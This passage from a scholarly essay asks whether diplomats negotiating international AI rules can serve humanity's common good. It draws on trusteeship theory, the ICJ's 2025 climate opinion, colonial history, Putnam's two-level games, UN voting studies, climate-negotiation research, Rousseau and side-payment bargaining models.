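The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, gave the phrase "trustees of humanity" some official standing in its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025 on states' climate obligations. The judges called intergenerational equity, or fairness between generations, an expression of the idea that "present generations are trustees of humanity", whose task is to preserve dignified living conditions and pass them on.

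In that sentence, the trustees are generations rather than states, and their heirs are not yet born, whereas Benvenisti was mostly concerned with foreigners who are alive now. The judges also held that intergenerational equity is a guide to interpreting rules that already apply, and cannot displace those rules or go beyond them. States must still take future generations into account when they decide how to meet their existing obligations.

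Other parts of the opinion come closer to Benvenisti's theory without using his phrase. The Court held that customary international law, which binds states without a treaty, obliges them to prevent significant harm to the environment. This duty is not limited to harm that passes directly from one country to its neighbour. A state must use all the means reasonably available to it, but it need not succeed. These means can include assessing risks and notifying and consulting other states. States must also co-operate to protect the environment, partly because uncoordinated efforts may achieve little.

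A government that did all this for AI would be doing much of what Benvenisti asks. But these duties concern the environment, and a lawyer would need a further argument to extend them to an AI model that helps someone make a weapon. The duties also require a state to consult other states, and those states may not consult the people at risk. The opinion is also not legally binding (JusticeInfo, *Climate justice*, 2025).

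Benvenisti responded in an essay, *Trustees of Humanity* (2026). He finds a "striking convergence" between the opinion and his theory. He argues that the opinion supports the theory because the Court rejected a purely domestic view of a state's responsibilities, placed sovereignty within a wider order and required states to consider others. He also credits the Court with developing the theory in ways he had not foreseen. These claims fall short of saying that the judges adopted his theory. He thinks the theory can also settle when states' obligations over greenhouse gas emissions arise, which the judges left open. This is a proposal for what lawyers should do next, and the Court has not endorsed it.

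### Trusteeship and empire

For centuries, governments justified taking other people's land by claiming to look after humanity. Fitzmaurice (2015), in *Sovereign Trusteeship and Empire*, shows that colonisers relied on the same principles as today's theory: human fellowship, the efficient use of resources and concern for the interests of others. In 1612 William Strachey, the Virginia Company's secretary in its American colony, argued that "common fellowship" gave the English a right to trade with the native people, and that they could use force if they met violence. A few years earlier, the company's members had privately discussed publishing a justification for the colony. They decided to wait until the Powhatans, who lived there, acted against them, and expected the size of their own supply fleet to provoke this. Another promoter, Robert Gray, concluded that the conquered would be "vanquished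 to their unspeakable profite and gaine".

The Berlin Conference of 1884–5 is an even more uncomfortable precedent for delegates. Ambassadors of the great powers met to settle rules for occupying Africa, and declared that they wanted to further the "moral and material well-being" of its people. Travers Twiss, an eminent British jurist, attended with the British delegation. He was also secretly working for King Leopold II of Belgium, and was writing the constitution of what became Leopold's Congo Free State. That state curtailed the slave trade but effectively enslaved its own population, and several million people died as a result.

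Fitzmaurice thinks the idea may still be useful. He regards political concepts as tools that people can put to new purposes, as they did with gunpowder and antibiotics. But he thinks this vocabulary is unusually easy to manipulate, and that one can tell what a speaker is doing with it only from the context.

Benvenisti replies that trusteeship also has a respectable history as a restraint on power. English judges used the idea from the seventeenth century to limit what officeholders could do, and Gandhi, who knew how empires had abused the word, asked the rich to act as trustees for the poor. Benvenisti prefers "trusteeship" to the cleaner-sounding "stewardship" because its history of abuse reminds people to watch the trustee. He argues that people should distrust their trustees, who must prove that they are serving the people they claim to serve.

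His most important reply is that the duties he proposes restrict the state that has them. They oblige it to let foreigners speak when it makes its own decisions, and do not permit it to intervene in another country. Luban adds that the former colonies are now sovereign states and would be trustees themselves, so nobody would be a colonial subject.

Luban is right about legal status but gives a little too little weight to power, since a formally equal state can still depend on a stronger one for nearly all its computing. Benvenisti's reply is better, and it suggests checking whether a delegate who invokes humanity is seeking to restrict their own government or someone else's. A government that denied a poor country advanced chips "to protect humanity", without consulting anyone there, would be following the old pattern. Even if it were right about the danger, it would not have acted as the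 kind of trustee Benvenisti describes.

### Are the duties well founded, and are they minimal?

The human rights lawyer Christopher McCrudden sympathises with the idea that states have duties abroad, but he doubts the foundations of Benvenisti's argument. In his contribution to the *AJIL Symposium* (2013), he objects that Benvenisti does not explain why people have equal moral worth, which makes it hard to know what follows from it. Someone could accept equal worth and conclude only that states must not violate foreigners' human rights. McCrudden also finds no historical evidence that humanity granted territory to states on conditions. This weakens the argument from common ownership of the earth if Benvenisti meant it as history, but it leaves the argument from self-determination largely unaffected.

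Straumann (2015) raises a different historical doubt in *Early Modern Sovereignty and Its Limits*. Early modern writers borrowed from the Roman law of property and contract to restrain rulers, but always to protect the ruler's own people. He thinks duties to outsiders fit better with what the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius called imperfect duties, duties of beneficence rather than strict justice. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel wrote that a state owes another whatever it owes itself, as far as the other really needs help and the state can give it without neglecting its own people. This is very close to Benvenisti's position, but Vattel also defended European settlement on land that he thought its inhabitants were not really using.

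McCrudden's objection to the duty's scope is more practical. When British politicians talked of defying the European Court of Human Rights over prisoners' votes, they may have encouraged much less democratic governments to defy it too. If Britain must take such effects into account, the duty covers almost everything a government does, and McCrudden wonders whether judges and think-tank writers would have it as well. He denies that such a broad duty is "minimal". He also notes that Haiti and the United States would owe each other the same duties.

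The point about Haiti seems less serious than it sounds. Haiti's decisions about AI affect few Americans, so it would have to hear from few of them, and Benvenisti expects his theory to restrain powerful countries most. But the point about scope is a good one, because almost any rule for a widely used AI model affects someone abroad, and a ministry that had to consult everyone affected would never finish. A workable version of the theory needs a threshold, such as a serious risk to health, livelihood or security. Von Bogdandy and Schmalz, who broadly welcome the theory, think Benvenisti makes the world look too uniform and that a state's sovereignty should partly depend on its own constitution. That would let countries hear foreigners in different ways, though it might also give reluctant governments an excuse not to hear them.

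McCrudden suggests enlightened self-interest, promises and membership of a common community as more modest grounds for duties to outsiders. These would often be enough. For example, a country that exports AI has good commercial reasons not to harm its customers. Trusteeship is needed when a government would gain from harming foreigners, has not promised to refrain, and does not recognise any community to which the victims belong.

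### Who would enforce the trust?

A beneficiary can ordinarily take a dishonest trustee to court, but the patient in Nairobi has no court in which to sue the United States for failing to consider her. McCrudden notes that the obligations Benvenisti proposes could not be enforced from outside the state, although people could use them in political arguments and perhaps in legal ones before the state's own courts. Benvenisti accepts that somebody has to monitor the trustees, and describes finding effective ways to do it as the challenge ahead.

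Courts can also fail to hold trustees to their duties. In *Empire and the Political Economy of Fiduciary Law*, Davis recounts how the Dakota writer Zitkala-Ŝa investigated Oklahoma's probate system, which dealt with the property of members of Native nations. She and her co-authors found "legalized plunder". If the people who run the courts side with the trustee, a legal trust may simply make theft look respectable.

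International law has made some progress towards recognising duties to foreigners. Luban mentions World Trade Organization tribunals that have read bans on discrimination as requiring governments to consider foreigners' interests. He also mentions the Aarhus Convention, an environmental treaty that lets citizens of one member state get information from another. The final report of Benvenisti's research project, CORDIS's *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, holds that the law already imposes duties towards outsiders without acknowledging the trusteeship theory. But Luban thinks a general responsibility to humanity is not yet law, though it should be. These views are compatible, since states may have scattered duties in trade or environmental law without having a general one. Luban also concedes that states would be tempted to leave the burden to others.

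### Serving two sets of beneficiaries

A trustee with several beneficiaries must normally treat them even-handedly, unless the terms of the trust allow otherwise. Benvenisti lets the state favour its citizens. To that extent, calling the state a "trustee" overstates what foreigners get. They are more like neighbours who have a right to speak at a planning meeting but can't stop the committee from approving an extension.

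Luban notes that Benvenisti largely avoids conflicts between the interests of citizens and those of humanity by concentrating on accommodations that require no sacrifice. Luban's own answer is that citizens are part of humanity too. Controlling a threat to world peace is in their interest even if it requires sacrifices now, and a government's duty to its people includes their grandchildren. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler to show how much we care about later generations. If you learned that an asteroid would destroy all human life thirty days after your death, much of what you do would probably lose its meaning.

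This works well for catastrophes, because a pandemic that starts with AI would kill the exporter's grandchildren as well as the importer's. It doesn't help much with ordinary harms, because a country might profit for a century by selling slightly dangerous software to people its citizens will never meet.

Voters might know this and not care. Luban replies that democracy has never included a right to do whatever the majority wants. A majority has no right to vote for a war of aggression, for instance. That is true, but it shows only that majority rule has some limits. Deciding how much to spend on protecting foreigners looks much more like ordinary politics than like launching a war, and voters can reasonably expect to have the last word on most ordinary political decisions.

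### What would change in a delegate's instructions

The government in the earlier example told its delegate to block a three-day reporting rule for serious AI failures because the reports would invite lawsuits and help foreign competitors. If it accepted Benvenisti's theory, its officials would have to estimate what the rule would do for patients abroad, and give foreign hospitals and patients' groups a chance to comment, before drafting anything. They could collect comments simply by publishing the proposal and reading the replies.

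The instructions themselves might then tell the delegate to:

- accept any amendment that protects foreigners at no cost to her country, without waiting for approval;
- explain any refusal in terms that the affected people could examine;
- ask for new instructions if evidence emerged that the harm could be catastrophic, since her government might then have to accept some cost.

Confidential reports to regulators would address most of the worry about competitors. The government would then have to accept confidential reporting or say what cost remained. If that cost were lawsuits from people the product had injured, the delegate would be embarrassed to say so aloud. But the theory would not stop a government from refusing an expensive rule after a fair hearing, and a cynical ministry could collect the comments and ignore them.

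A delegate with such instructions could serve foreigners to some extent while following them exactly. She would still fail the authorisation test, but her reports home would become more important. If the delegate from Kenya told her that hospitals there could not cope with a late warning, her report would be one way for her government to learn of the problem.

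## How much freedom do delegates have, and how do they use it?

A delegate who wants to help people in other countries is limited by her instructions, which set out what she may agree to, and by politics at home, which determines what her country will carry out. Some delegates have much more freedom than others. Researchers have a harder time establishing how delegates use that freedom, because votes can be counted but the motives behind them can only be asked about.

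### Bargaining abroad, approval at home

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the American political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) gave the standard account of how domestic politics limits a negotiator. He described many international negotiations as two-level games, in which a leader bargains with foreign counterparts at one table and with party figures, ministries and interest groups at another. She may lose her job at the second table over a concession that makes sense at the first. Robert Strauss, who negotiated for the United States in the Tokyo Round of trade talks, recalled spending as much time bargaining with American industry, unions and Congress as with foreign governments.

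Putnam divides international negotiation into two stages. Delegates reach a tentative agreement, and then each side's constituents accept or reject it. Any amendment reopens the talks. A country's win-set is the set of agreements its constituents would accept. Constituents can reject an agreement without a vote. If a government promises austerity and its unions refuse to cooperate, the agreement fails even though no parliament rejected it. Domestic politics can defeat a non-binding declaration on AI in the same way.

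Suppose two countries are negotiating over how strict an AI safety rule should be, on a scale from 0 (no rule) to 100 (the strictest rule anyone has proposed). One country exports AI and could win domestic approval for anything from 20 to 60. The other imports AI and could win domestic approval for anything from 50 to 90. An agreement has to fall inside both ranges, so it must be between 50, the importer's minimum, and 60, the exporter's maximum.

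Now suppose both delegates have read the same accident reports and privately think the right answer is 85. They could agree on 85 and the importing country would approve it, but the exporter's legislature would reject it and the rule would protect nobody. Putnam calls it "involuntary defection" when a delegate breaks a promise only because she can't get it approved at home. The strictest rule these two delegates can get both countries to approve is 60.

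A narrow win-set can be an advantage. If the exporter's companies persuade its legislature to reject anything above 55, the range of possible deals shrinks to 50–55 and the importer has to settle for less. This gives delegates a reason to cite opposition at home and to exaggerate it, though a dictator's envoy finds it harder to do this convincingly. But if the legislature's maximum falls to 45, the ranges no longer overlap and the two sides can't agree on a rule.

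It still matters who the delegates are, because they choose a point within the overlap. Two delegates who care about accident victims will settle on 60, but an exporter's delegate who cares only about her country's costs will hold out for 50. Many more people could be injured at 50 than at 60.

A delegate with good intentions can also prevent a deal. Both delegates have to consent, so one who refuses on principle to sign anything below 85 will get no agreement. Putnam's example is Woodrow Wilson and the Treaty of Versailles. Putnam cites evidence that perhaps 80 per cent of the American public and of the Senate would have supported the treaty with certain reservations, which Britain and France could accept. But Wilson told the French ambassador "I shall consent to nothing", and the United States never ratified the treaty.

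### Moving the limits

The limits in this example were fixed, but real delegates spend much of their time trying to move them. The importing country could offer faster approval to foreign AI products that meet the new rule. If this is expected to bring jobs to a few undecided districts, some legislators in the exporting country might change sides, and its maximum might rise from 60 to 70. Putnam points out that the value of such an offer depends on whose support it wins, so a small concession that wins over a few undecided people may be enough even when one worth a billion dollars to existing supporters would change nothing.

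Putnam's main case is the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, the United States agreed to lift controls on domestic oil prices, and Japan agreed to pursue 7 per cent growth. A minority in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but could not get it adopted. Helmut Schmidt, the German chancellor, posed as reluctant to the end, although his closest advisers knew that he "let himself be pushed" into something he privately favoured. American officials sometimes asked their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports. Putnam concludes that neither the foreign pressure nor the domestic minorities alone would have been enough to change these policies.

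The leaders at Bonn each thought they were serving their own country, so the summit is no evidence that they aimed at a wider good. It does suggest that a delegate who wants a stricter AI rule should look for allies in other countries' health ministries and hospitals as well as at the negotiating table. Foreign pressure can also backfire. Putnam thought this was less common, but more likely when the public sees the foreigners as adversaries. For example, an American senator may find a safety rule harder to support once China has demanded it.

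Delegates can also influence who takes an interest. Presenting the rule as a matter of patient safety will make doctors and hospital managers want a say, while presenting it as part of a technological race will bring in defence ministries. Putnam observed that when an issue becomes politically prominent, it often draws in people who would not much mind if the talks failed, and this shrinks the win-set. That is one reason most professional diplomats value secrecy. Secrecy also makes it harder for voters, and for anybody abroad, to find out how a delegate has used her freedom.

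Instructions can be narrower than the win-set. Suppose the exporter's legislature is considering two versions of a rule on reporting AI failures, one requiring confidential reports and the other public reports. Forty-five per cent of members would accept only confidential reports, and another 45 per cent would accept only public ones. The remaining 10 per cent prefer public reports but would accept either. In a vote between the two versions, public reports would win by 55 to 45, so the government might instruct its delegate to accept nothing else. Yet confidential reports would also beat no agreement by 55 to 45. If the other country will accept only confidential reports, the instruction rules out a deal that both countries would have approved.

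Putnam adapted this arithmetic to argue that divided governments can sometimes strike deals more easily than united ones. The same arithmetic means that one of the most useful things a conscientious delegate can do is tell her ministry when her instructions are too restrictive.

Putnam usually had heads of government in mind, and they can do things that most delegates can't. Jimmy Carter's White House, for example, offered public works projects to help win over senators who were hesitant about the Panama Canal Treaty. A career diplomat can suggest wording, sound out other delegations and tell her capital what would be acceptable abroad, but offers like Carter's have to come from someone more senior.

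### Delegates who write their own instructions

In principle, a diplomat at the UN votes as her foreign ministry tells her to. The ministry may have to consult other departments, agree a national position and send it to New York before the vote, which takes staff. In the decade to 2010, the General Assembly passed between 277 and 360 resolutions every session. A large ministry can prepare a position on all of them, but a small one has to choose which ones to cover, and its diplomats often get their instructions late or not at all.

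The German political scientist Diana Panke has studied what happens then. In *Why do states change positions in the United Nations General Assembly?*, Brazys and Panke examined the many resolutions that return year after year under the same title. They found 154 that had gone to a vote between 1999 and 2010, and counted 19,698 occasions on which a state changed its position on one of them. They also drew on more than 60 interviews with diplomats in New York and on leaked American cables.

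China and India changed position about three times in a typical session and the United States about five times. The Republic of the Congo averaged nearly 25 changes, and Vanuatu, Tuvalu, Saint Lucia and São Tomé and Príncipe more than 30 each. In the statistical model, the poorest countries had an 18.5 per cent chance of changing position on a given vote, nearly seven times that of the richest.

Brazys and Panke favour the explanation that poor countries often have no settled position, which leaves the choice to whichever diplomat is in New York. One interviewee said that in some small missions "delegates here write their own instructions", and that winning over such a delegate personally could achieve far more than formally approaching her capital. Another said that diplomats from his country did "what they see fit" unless the issue was important and politically sensitive.

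The figures probably exaggerate this freedom, because the count treats absence as a position. States were absent for about 12 per cent of their chances to vote, and a diplomat who votes one year and is in another meeting the next is counted as changing position without having decided anything. According to one of the leaked cables, for many island missions "just showing up for a vote is a major feat." The count also matches resolutions by title, not text, so some of the changes were responses to new wording. The interviews are therefore better evidence than the vote counts that some delegates decide for themselves.

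Delegates who get little instruction from their own capital may come under pressure from other governments. Brazys and Panke separated a state's first change of vote on a resolution from any later ones, reasoning that a single change may follow from new wording, while repeated switching suggests outside pressure. Countries that depended heavily on aid were less likely than others to make a first change but more likely to keep switching. First changes made up 25 of China's 28 changes, but only 125 of The Gambia's 361. This pattern is consistent with donors buying votes but, as Brazys and Panke acknowledge, does not prove that they did. The cable about the island missions recommended spending time with their delegates and giving them written talking points to pass on to their own governments.

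An uninstructed delegate may be unusually free to vote for what she thinks is good for humanity, but she may also be unusually easy to pressure. The voting record doesn't show whether she followed her own judgment or gave in to pressure.

Small delegations face similar problems in talks about AI. Government experts have met at the UN since 2017 to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Bhila writes in *Strained missions* that many small states from the Global South have struggled to take part because their diplomats have trouble finding the time and expertise, even though these weapons threaten those states in particular. Freedom to negotiate is of little use to a delegate who has nobody to ask whether a proposed technical limit would work. If delegates have the most freedom on matters their governments consider minor, they will probably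 lose some of it as AI becomes more important to those governments.

### What climate negotiators told a researcher

Voting records reveal little about what delegates believe. The most detailed attempt to find out studied climate negotiators, who, like those discussing AI, bargain for particular states over a danger that crosses borders. In *Mindmade Politics*, Milkoreit (2013) interviewed 55 participants in the UN climate negotiations, including diplomats and people from campaign groups and businesses. She sorted the diplomats into six groups by their countries' emissions (high, medium or low) and vulnerability to climate change (high or low).

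She turned each interview into a "cognitive-affective map", a diagram that connects the ideas a person mentioned and marks whether the person felt good or bad about each one. The maps record what individuals thought in 2012, but they are hard to compare because she kept the interviewees' own words and no two people used the same terms.

Milkoreit's second method, called Q method, dealt with that problem. Several months after the interviews, she invited all 55 people to rank a set of statements online, and 28 accepted. Q method compares people's whole rankings, whereas an ordinary survey would count how many people agreed with each statement. It then groups similar rankings, and each group represents a shared belief system.

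She found six belief systems, named The International Community, A Minilateral Club (a small group of states), The Market, Individuals, The Developed World and The Irresponsible West. They differ mainly in the type of actor a person concentrates on, which affects what that person thinks the problem is and who should solve it. Someone who thinks mainly about markets and someone who thinks mainly about the West's irresponsibility can attend the same meeting and disagree about its purpose. The study is good evidence that negotiators hold these views, but only 28 people did the ranking, an average of fewer than five per belief system, so it is poor evidence of how common each view is.

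She found that many state representatives also identified with groups larger than their country, and some with humanity itself. Ideas about what is right or just were prominent in every group of diplomats except those from high-emitting countries with low vulnerability.

*Rationality and Ethics*, Milkoreit's short paper for negotiators, gives examples of these ideas, including solidarity based on shared humanity, a duty of the rich to help the poor, and a responsibility to act that falls on every affluent person, including those in poor countries. She points out that these duties fall on individuals or on communities wider than a state, neither of which has a formal place in the negotiations. Delegates who believe in these duties still have to defend national interests. She writes that nobody at the talks is in charge of protecting humanity, poor people or future generations.

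Milkoreit thinks the difference in moral outlook comes partly from the kind of harm a person has in mind. People who picture deaths and ruined homes tend to talk about right and wrong, while people who worry about the price of electricity tend to weigh costs and benefits. In November 2013, days after Typhoon Haiyan devastated the Philippines, the country's lead negotiator, Yeb Saño, began a fast at the climate talks in Warsaw and said he would continue until the talks made significant progress. He was trying to change what the other delegates thought the talks were about, and he did not need a new negotiating position to do so. Milkoreit doubts how far he could succeed, because delegates from elsewhere might understand his grief but could not easily feel it.

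These interviews are good evidence that a delegate can represent her country and also think of herself as part of humanity, but much weaker evidence that thinking this way affects how she negotiates. Milkoreit studied private beliefs and accepted that mandates usually stop negotiators from acting on them, except in small and developing countries, where the head of the delegation often has considerable freedom to set the national position. People also like to describe themselves to interviewers as decent. Milkoreit found that participants neglected climate tipping points and seriously undervalued the distant future, so the humanity they identified with may have been mostly people alive today.

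Self-interest could also explain her finding about norms. Delegates from vulnerable countries have a great deal to gain if rich polluters have a moral duty to help them, while delegates from high-emitting countries with little to fear from climate change would mostly have to pay. We would therefore expect the first group to talk about justice and the second not to, even if nobody in either group cared about it.

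### Convenient fairness and selfish representatives

A survey of people around the world who worked on international climate policy supports this suspicion. Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2010), in *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations*, asked them which principles of fairness the major parties to the talks supported. One principle would give every person on Earth an equal right to emit. Others would make the biggest polluters or the richest countries pay most, or would let countries keep their existing shares of emissions. The researchers then compared the answers with estimates of what each principle would cost each party. The ranking of costs explained much of the support that respondents perceived, which suggests that parties favoured principles that would cost them less.

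The delegates may still have been sincere. Self-interest can influence what people find fair, and a delegate who has spent ten years defending equal emissions per person may believe in it completely. The survey measured what informed people thought parties supported, so it cannot distinguish a cynical delegate from a sincere one whose convictions happen to benefit her country financially. It does suggest that a delegate's appeal to fairness is better evidence of her motives when the principle would cost her country money.

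Milkoreit's interviews provide a modest test of this kind. Diplomats from countries with high emissions and high vulnerability to climate change also talked about norms, although strict duties to cut emissions would have been expensive for their countries. But those countries would also gain from a stable climate, so self-interest could still explain why their diplomats talked about norms.

Delegates' motives also depend on who gets chosen. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) investigates this with a game. In the original version, which Milinski published with other colleagues in 2008, six students received €40 each and could pay part of it into a common fund over ten rounds. They kept whatever they had left if the fund reached €120, but risked losing it all if the fund fell short. A fair share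 was therefore €20, but each player did best by paying less and letting the others make up the difference.

In the 2016 experiment, some participants played through representatives, whom their groups could re-elect or replace after each game. The groups tended to elect selfish players. These representatives kept contributing less than their share, and fairer players on the other side made up nearly all of the shortfall because otherwise everyone would probably have lost. The researchers call this strategy extortion. Everyone ended up better off than if the fund had failed, but the selfish representatives and the people who had elected them gained the most.

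If voters behave like this, a minister who puts humanity first may not keep her job for long. Selfish representatives helped produce an outcome that was good for everyone in the game, but real talks also affect people who have no representative. Most real delegates are appointed diplomats who work under instructions, which the players did not have. The experiment is better evidence of the kind of representative people choose when money is at stake than of how foreign ministry staff behave.

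### Do talks change minds?

Delegates' motives may change after the talks begin. Diplomats meet the same colleagues for years, and Panke, Hohlstein and Polat note in *Constitutions of international organisations* that they exchange legal, factual and moral arguments as well as stating national positions. Perhaps some of them come to care about a wider group than the one that sent them.

Much of the research on this concerns Brussels, where national officials work together more closely than almost anywhere else. Checkel (2005), in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, distinguished three reasons why an official might start to follow a group's norms: she expects to gain from it, she learns what people expect of someone in her position and does it without much thought, or her colleagues persuade her that the norms are right. Her behaviour looks the same in each case, at least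 until circumstances change. An official who follows the norms for the rewards stops when the rewards stop, and one who is playing a role may stop when she changes jobs, but one who has been persuaded will probably keep her new beliefs when she leaves. Checkel concluded that European institutions had uneven and often surprisingly weak effects on the people who worked in them, and had not produced a new identity to replace the national one.

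Lewis (2005), in *The Janus Face of Brussels*, found stronger effects in the committee where the member states' ambassadors to the EU meet every week to prepare decisions for their ministers. The committee handles a very wide range of business, mostly out of public view. Lewis interviewed its members and reconstructed their negotiations over a directive that let EU citizens vote in local elections wherever they lived in the Union. He found that the ambassadors trusted each other, explained their domestic difficulties frankly and tried to help colleagues who were in trouble with their own governments. They stayed loyal to their countries but also felt responsible for keeping the committee's work moving.

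Lewis's evidence fits enlightened self-interest nearly as well as a change in loyalty, because an ambassador who helps a colleague today can expect help next month. The wider loyalty he describes is also limited to a group of governments with a shared legal system. A delegate could become devoted to her fellow negotiators and give no more thought than before to people outside the negotiations. Few AI forums meet nearly as often as this committee, so even this limited loyalty would have less chance to develop in most of them.

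Climate negotiators also seem to trust one another to some extent. In *The role of trust in the international climate negotiations*, Schroeder, Beyers and colleagues found moderate to high trust between people at the talks but rather low trust in the political process. They interviewed only 11 people, three of them government delegates, so this is weak evidence at best. If the finding is right, a delegate might believe what a foreign colleague tells her and still doubt that the colleague's government will act on it.

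The best-known case for persuasion is the negotiation of the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. In *The Discursive Process of Legalization*, Deitelhoff (2009) asked why states created a fairly strong and independent court when several of the most powerful governments wanted a weak one under the Security Council's control. Many other governments were also cautious in the early 1990s, but by the final conference in Rome in 1998, a large majority supported an independent court. The conference adopted its statute by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. Deitelhoff argues that bargaining power can't explain this. In her account, a group of mostly small and medium-sized states worked with campaigners to create "islands of persuasion", settings in the negotiations where good arguments counted for more than usual, and governments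 changed their view of their own interests.

She has strong evidence that positions changed and moved away from what the strongest states wanted. It is harder to show that arguments caused the change, because a government may also join a growing coalition to avoid being isolated, or because campaigners have embarrassed it at home. Samuel (2025), in *The Normative Influence of Climate Movements on the UNFCCC COP Negotiations*, describes a similar mixture in climate talks, based on 20 expert interviews and the main decisions of the annual conferences. She found that movements introduced moral ideas such as climate justice, and that sympathetic states and individual negotiators helped get them into the formal talks, while governments that depended on fossil fuels resisted. Some of those negotiators may have been persuaded by the ideas, while others may have used them to support a position they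 already held.

A delegate who is persuaded by an argument usually has to persuade her capital before her country's position changes. Putnam reports something like this at Bonn, where one reluctant German came to support the stimulus after a notably cautious organisation of central bankers had endorsed it. Powerful governments are under less pressure to listen. The United States voted against the Court's statute in Rome and has never joined. It could not stop the others from adopting it, because the conference decided by vote. Under the consensus rule, a single unpersuaded government could have blocked the statute for everyone.

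## Can a bargain among national interests produce the global common good?

Delegates who want only to serve their own countries might together serve everyone, just as a baker who wants only to earn a living still feeds the town. To consider this idea in its strongest form, assume that every delegate faithfully serves her nation and every state keeps its promises. Their bargain could pass the outcome test even though none of them aims at humanity's good.

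### Rousseau's two wills

The Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau doubted that private interests add up to a common one. In "Whether the General Will Is Fallible", a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762; Standard Ebooks edition), he distinguished the will of all, which is the sum of what each person privately wants, from the general will, which considers only the interest people have in common. He thought the general will is what remains of the private wills after you take away "the pluses and minuses that cancel one another".

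If three men fish in the same lake, each would like to catch more and have the others catch less, and these wishes cancel. All three also want the lake to have fish next year, and that wish remains. *La distinction rousseauiste entre volonté de tous et volonté générale* quotes the philosopher Joshua Cohen's game-theoretic version of this point, in which the general will is the choice of the cooperative solution and the will of all is the worse result people get without cooperating. The article objects that readings of this kind miss part of Rousseau's mathematics, but they capture why he thought the difference between the two wills mattered.

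Rousseau warned that private interests fail to cancel out when citizens form factions. There are then only as many votes as factions, and if one faction outgrows all the others, its private opinion wins. A diplomatic conference consists entirely of factions. Rousseau's second-best remedy was to have as many factions as possible and keep them from becoming unequal. The world's nearly 200 states meet the first condition, but they are extremely unequal.

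Rousseau had already applied the idea to foreign affairs in *A Discourse on Political Economy* (1755). A state's will is general for its own citizens but only a particular will for everyone else, so a well-governed republic can still start an unjust war. He wrote that a man may be a devout priest or a brave soldier "and yet a bad citizen". By the same reasoning, an excellent ambassador may be a bad citizen of what he called the "great city of the world". He thought duties to humanity come before duties to one's country, but that people feel their private interests more strongly in smaller groups.

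### Three accounts of the common good

Whether a bargain can produce the common good depends partly on what the common good is. One answer is that it is the greatest total welfare, found by adding up everyone's gains, subtracting their losses, and choosing the option with the largest total.

Another answer is that the common good consists of interests everyone shares, such as bodily safety, and the things that protect those interests, such as clean air. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good* reserves the term for roughly this idea and treats total welfare as a rival. On most such views, people owe one another concern for these shared interests because they belong to the same political community. It is debatable whether humanity is a community in that sense, but everyone has an interest in not dying of an engineered disease.

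The remaining answer is that the common good is whatever a fair procedure yields. Pluralists such as the political scientist Robert Dahl understood democracy as fair bargaining among groups, none of which has to think about the good of the whole. Deliberative democrats such as Cohen hold the stricter view that people must give reasons others could accept, which rules out "it would be good for my group." A conference of delegates who represent only their own countries could meet Dahl's standard but could hardly meet Cohen's.

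These accounts can conflict. Suppose a rule on automated translation would save a billion people $10 each and put 10,000 translators out of work. The rule would probably increase total welfare but do little for anyone's safety. On a fair-procedure view, we would first want to know whether the translators had a say.

### How a bargain can work

Suppose an AI-exporting country is negotiating with Brazil and Kenya over a rule requiring companies to report failures in medical AI. The invented figures below show, in billions of dollars, how each outcome compares with having no rule.

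| | Exporter | Brazil | Kenya | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule without payment | −1 | +6 | +6 | +11 |
| Rule, and Brazil pays the exporter 2 | +1 | +4 | +6 | +11 |

The exporter's delegate vetoes the rule at first, although it would do far more good than harm. Brazil then offers the exporter 2, and all three countries gain. Economists call this a side payment. It need not be cash. Brazil might instead offer faster approval for the exporter's products. The payment creates no wealth, but without it the exporter would block the rule. Kenya gets its 6 without paying anything, which may tempt Brazil to wait for Kenya to pay instead.

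Nobody in this example cared about anyone else's country, and Brazil took the exporter's loss into account only because the exporter could refuse. The best argument for bargaining among national interests is that each delegate knows her own country's needs better than a foreigner would, and can block a deal until the others make up for her country's losses. Bargaining works especially well when interests are complementary. If the exporter mainly wants quick access to foreign markets and the importers mainly want early warnings, each side can give up something it values less for something it values more.

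Christiano (2015), in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, defends state consent from a cosmopolitan starting point. He argues that states are still by far the most important means by which ordinary people can hold large political institutions to account, so anyone who wants people to have a say in international law should begin by requiring the consent of their states. Posner and Weisbach (2013), in *International Paretianism*, argue that a climate treaty should leave no state that joins it worse off, and that people should stop trying to use such treaties to right past wrongs or redistribute wealth. This is good advice about what states will sign, but a state that profits from an injustice may refuse to sign a treaty for that reason.

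Compensation has worked in practice. Hovi and Sprinz describe in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* how European governments negotiated limits on pollution from large power plants in the 1980s, when each had a veto. Britain was the most reluctant. The others compensated Britain's allies rather than Britain itself, and Britain gave way once it was isolated.

But the price can be unfair. The exporter loses only 1 from the reporting rule, while Brazil and Kenya together gain 12, so the exporter could try to charge them almost 12 for its consent. In *Against Consent*, Guzman (2012) describes a country that pollutes a river. If no law forbids this, countries downstream have to bribe, persuade or shame it into stopping, and its legal right to pollute gives it more bargaining power. If the exporter's 1 comes from selling machines whose faults it conceals, Brazil is in a similar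 position to the downstream countries. Paying may still be worth it for the patients' sake.

Brazil also can't see the exporter's accounts. The exporter's delegate may claim a loss of 3, and the two sides may argue for years over a rule that both would accept. In *Harmonization and Side Payments in Political Cooperation*, Harstad (2007) found in a formal model that payments help countries fit a policy to local conditions but also cause conflict and delay when countries have private information.

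Payments can also affect whom governments choose as delegates. *Do Side Payments Help?* (Harstad, 2008) presents another model, in which governments that can use payments do better by sending delegates who value the agreement less, because such delegates can hold out for more. These delegates then agree to too little. In this model, payments do more harm than good when the countries are similar and the project's value is typically large but uncertain. The exporter and Brazil are not similar, so payments would probably help them. Still, a government that expects to be paid has a reason not to send a delegate who cares much about foreign patients.

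### People outside the talks

Suppose three countries with large AI industries agree to test medical models less thoroughly before exporting them. The three countries gain 3, 2 and 1 from the deal, while patients in countries outside the talks lose 10. Every delegate has done her job and every participating state is better off, but the world is worse off by 4.

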